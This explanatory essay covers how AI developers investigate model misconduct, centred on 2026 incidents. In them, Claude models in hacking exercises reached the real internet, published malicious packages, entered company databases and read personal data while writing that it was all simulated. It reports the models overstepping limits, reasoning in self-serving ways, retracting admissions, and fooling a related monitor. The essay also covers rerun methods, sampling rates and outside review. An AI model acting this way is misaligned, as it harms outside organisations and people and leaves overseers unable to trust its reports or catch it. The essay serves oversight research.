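Suppose a model working on a customer's account attacks a website. The customer can say the model acted unprompted, and the developer can say the customer asked for the attack. Both could be wrong if a thief was using the customer's access key. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, recounts that Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen access against that customer's own systems and staff. Closing the account would then help the customer, even though accusing them of the attack would be a mistake.

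The July cases involved no customer. Anthropic trained the models, ran the tests without its usual safeguards, kept the transcripts and wrote the assessment, so the company under scrutiny also supplied the evidence and judged it. Its models also took part in the judging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude.

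A developer's claims about itself are most believable when they make it look bad. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which put most of the blame on the test set-up. In September, it also blamed the models and admitted that it had been wrong to leave certain exercises out of one model's training. Its more reassuring opinions, such as that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, need more outside checking.

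### What the models did

Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, gave it access. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What the logs show | What the model wrote about its target |
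|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a company's database | It was a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped | It was a replica of the internet, until the model recognised a real company's name |
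| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account | It was a real company taking part in the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information | It was part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for ending it didn't work. It tried that command or a similar one seven more times.

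### Confirming the act

Investigators should confirm that the act happened before anyone argues about motives. Their main evidence is usually a transcript, which is only as trustworthy as the system that recorded it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that developers should treat everything a suspect model outputs as untrusted and protect the recording systems like any other critical security equipment. He thinks the summer's incidents left so much evidence because current models are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct.

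Records that belong to someone else are even better evidence, because a model that had somehow altered its own transcript would not have altered those. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, so it had its own grounds for knowing what the package was. The owners of the database could look for the intrusion in their own logs.

Without a log, even a sympathetic investigator can't confirm an innocent explanation. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended job on a sensitive computing cluster to an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent started several sub-agents, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because nothing had recorded what the sub-agent was doing.

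Similarly, if a monitor reads only a small sample of a run, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic's monitors read 25 percent of the riskier actions by its common coding agents but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. If a monitor independently sampled 0.2 percent of the 1,881 actions in Mythos 5's run, it would have a 98 percent chance of reading at least one, but would read only about four on average.

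### Role-play, faulty tests and planted instructions

A flag can be right about what a model wrote and still not reveal a breach. For eleven months, a setting Anthropic meant for internal use switched off its bioweapon filters for outside contractors and stopped the system from recording flags. After discovering this in April 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model read what people had typed during that time. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from people whose job was to try to get dangerous answers. Anthropic found no worrying misuse in the remaining 62.

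Investigators can rule out this kind of explanation by checking who was running the session and why. They should also read everything the model read before it acted, since an outsider can hide commands in a web page or a file. Sometimes the operator's own instructions are the problem. In the case of the deleted jobs, old instructions had caused the main agent to start its sub-agents with permission checks turned off, so whoever had left those instructions in place was partly responsible.

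The hacking tests had a faulty set-up, in which the models were misinformed about the internet. Much of their training also takes place in simulations, so a model in doubt had some reason to guess that it was in another one. To test how far this explains their behavior, Anthropic took the outputs Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1 percent during the run. For the internal research model, in the period when it was deliberating about the question, the figures were 66 and 31 percent. The faulty set-up therefore better explains how the models reached the internet than why they kept treating it as fake.

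A separate set of tests supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection can't explain those actions, because the internet access was switched on deliberately.

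### Rerunning the situation with one fact changed

Developers can roughly rerun a model's act with one fact changed, which a court can't do with a burglary. They cut off the transcript just before the act, edit what the model has read, and let it continue many times. If the edit changes how often the model commits the act, the edited fact probably mattered.

Anthropic reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to uploading the malicious package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 percent. If the attack had depended on a sincere belief in the simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

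Mythos 5 did not stop for inconclusive evidence that the machine was live on the public internet. When Anthropic inserted a line stating this outright, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

The same method produced a different result for Opus 4.7, whose mistake was to assume it had permission. The model already accepted that the company was real, and extra evidence of that did not change its behavior. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut its rate of action against the company from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining action was just reading. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

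Reruns can also show that good behaviour was luck. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each group of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its choices depended heavily on earlier ones, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

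A weakness of these experiments is that the edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misbehaviour. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's own turns came after it. Starting a rerun late in the transcript may therefore make the model look worse than it would in a fresh session.

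Anthropic also ran exercises from start to finish in a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. But output identifying the setting as a simulation is correct in these tests, so a model's behaviour in them may not reliably predict what it would do to a real company.

### What the model's own account is worth

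In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked because they believed in the simulation. It based this on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In September it withdrew the claim and accepted that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had said.

There were already good reasons for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

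Yet written reasoning can be very good evidence of misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it had access to the reasoning, but 60 percent when it had access only to the actions.

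These findings are compatible because reasoning that incriminates a model is stronger evidence than reasoning that excuses it. An honest model would rarely write out a plan to cheat, so such a plan is strong evidence of cheating. But a model that was sincerely mistaken and a model that was making excuses would both write "this is a simulation", so that sentence hardly helps to tell them apart. Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. This passage is more telling because it shows that the model had recognized why it mattered whether the internet was real, yet it never systematically tested whether it was.

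Investigators can question a model afterwards by pausing a transcript and inserting a question, but the answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers under ordinary questioning, but in 27 percent when told that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled down its actions only 7 percent of the time. It took back the admission 56 percent of the time, and in those cases the two answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief.

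Confessions need checking too. Opus 4.7 first said it had permission in 75 percent of samples. When asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's working systems, the model withdrew the claim every time. That could be a sincere correction, or the model may tend to agree with leading questions. Testers could ask the same questions about a task the model did have permission to do. If it still confessed most of the time, its confession would be very weak evidence.

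Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real, but this tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. Another tool found signs of uncertainty in 11.6 percent of the relevant positions in the text, only 1.4 times the 8.2 percent found in similar text used as a control. Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence, which seems right.

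Anthropic settled on two charges: biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to do harm to finish the task. Both depend mainly on how the model treated the evidence. They can therefore be judged largely without settling what it means for a model to hold a belief, which Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about. A charge of deliberate deception would need much more support. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and it found no attempt by any of the models to hide what they had done.

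### AI judges that share the accused's mistakes

People couldn't read all of these reruns and answers, so Anthropic used AI models to grade most of them. It says it could not check every grade by hand and trusts comparisons between two conditions more than any single percentage. A grader that misses half of all harmful actions would report a true rate of 80 percent as 40 percent, and a true rate of 40 percent as 20 percent. Both figures would be too low, but the first would still be twice the second. The comparison becomes unreliable if the edit that separates the two conditions also affects how the grader scores.

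Figures on how often AI judges agree with people mostly come from easier work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between two chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81 percent. Choosing the better answer is a different skill from deciding whether a model broke a rule during a 34-hour run. Anthropic says only that the scores from its graders for biased reasoning seemed well calibrated when people reviewed individual transcripts.

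The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the model it monitors, as related models often do. Anthropic tested whether its routine monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the written claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed from the transcript, it flagged about 50 percent.

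Another Anthropic experiment suggests that the monitor and the model shared a blind spot. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts at key moments and asked nine Claude models whether the systems involved were real. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 said yes least often, between 0 and 22 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 said yes 65 percent of the time on one transcript and 79 percent on the other. The models were answering as if the transcript were their own, which isn't quite the monitor's job, but the results are a reason to try a different model as the judge.

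Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. For the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions. With the reasoning, it would have raised a flag only because the model eventually wrote down that it had harmed someone. A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review any case where the results disagree.

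### Flags raised and flags confirmed

No AI company appears to have published how often the flags from routine monitoring of its own models are confirmed. Anthropic comes closest. Its monitoring system sends about 50 cases a week to human researchers, according to ai.rud.is, but there is no published figure for how many are real. About 2,600 cases a year would easily be enough for a useful estimate of that share.

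The searches for past break-ins produced bigger numbers that are harder to interpret. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

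The 9.2 million flags shouldn't be described as nearly all false alarms, because a web address isn't an accusation. The more important unknown is how many incidents the search missed. It found all four known cases, but by the method used earlier for clean test records, four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47 percent. The search's designers also already knew about those four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* comments that almost no other developer could carry out a search this large, so other companies' silence about such incidents is weak evidence of whether they have had any.

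### What outsiders could conclude

Outside reviewers have seen very different amounts of evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that almost none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions.

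Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less evidence for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of its training and safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Based on examples that aren't public, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

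That review was informative partly because it was critical. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, and did neither. If the review had been favourable, readers would have had to wonder whether there was an unfavourable one they never saw.

More access for an assessor doesn't always mean the public learns more. METR saw a lot of internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to list the kinds involved. Even with its access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

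METR is also investigating the four break-ins, under an agreement that lets it read other transcripts and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The agreement helped even before the investigation had properly started, because Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR. Members of Congress, by contrast, have had to request information by letter. After Anthropic's first reply, Casar's office asked for the company's rules on when to report incidents to its leaders, the victims and the government, and for a list of what the company still didn't know.

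### Accusing a customer of copying the model

Sometimes a developer accuses its customers of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, but American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, with some confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity.

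On 8 September three American security agencies went further and accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. With that defence, the officials disputed whether anyone had done wrong without denying that Chinese companies had trained on American outputs, but this isn't an admission by any one company.

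If a company does deny the facts, the same four claims must hold as in the data-centre case: the traffic is real, its purpose is training, the named company is behind the accounts, and the use breaks a rule. Anthropic published totals and a general description of its methods, but not the logs, so outsiders can't check the link between the accounts and the companies. Publishing the logs could help other customers avoid detection, but an independent expert could examine them under a protective order, as in the disputes over DNA software.

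The developer also can't easily prove what the traffic was for. Sixteen million exchanges are far more than most customers need, but a reseller passing on requests from thousands of users could also produce heavy traffic. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts distillation as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model improves on tests of risky skills. Anthropic has trained models on Claude's transcripts to measure that improvement, which can show that copying would work but not that a particular company did it. A model that sounds like Claude isn't proof either, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote. The best evidence would be the accused company's training records, which only that company can produce.

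### Matching the response to the evidence

The more a response costs an innocent party, the more of these questions the developer should settle first:

| Response | Evidence that should normally be enough | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a session | One flag from a tested monitor | Cause and intent |
| Withdraw a customer's access | Logs that connect the act to the customer, and the customer's answer | What the model believed |
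| Retrain the model | Reruns in which the behaviour recurs, and a likely cause | Whether the behaviour was deliberate |
| Withdraw the model | A real chance of serious harm in ordinary use that safeguards wouldn't stop | Whether the behaviour was deliberate |

Stopping a session usually wastes only some computing and user time, so a monitor can do it without waiting for a person. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pausing the run before reviewing it would have been safer. Anthropic now has monitors that halt tests and training when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

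A low threshold still annoys innocent people. The anti-hacking filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three break-ins Anthropic tested them on, but they reacted to the instructions, before the model had done anything. They would react the same way to an honest security tester. That is acceptable for blocking one request, but a customer should get a chance to explain before losing an account over it, especially as the account may have been stolen.

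The reruns are most useful for retraining, where the developer needs to know what to fix. Opus 4.7 needs to learn to check whether it has permission, and Mythos 5 needs to learn to take evidence seriously. Anthropic continued training a half-finished version of Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward respecting limits. That version's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The released version scored 4.1.

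Developers should avoid retraining a model by penalising incriminating thoughts. When Baker and colleagues tried this, the model learned to go on cheating without writing about it, which would deprive the next investigation of some of its best evidence.

A developer has several options between retraining a model and withdrawing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its riskier training environments for weeks after the incidents. It already offered Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, and sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with stronger filters. Withdrawing both would have made sense if the behaviour was likely in everyday work and the filters wouldn't catch it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but its tests before release had failed to predict the break-ins. A developer has a lot of revenue to lose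 from withdrawing a model, so an outside evaluator that has read the transcripts should be able to publish its view of that decision without the developer's permission.
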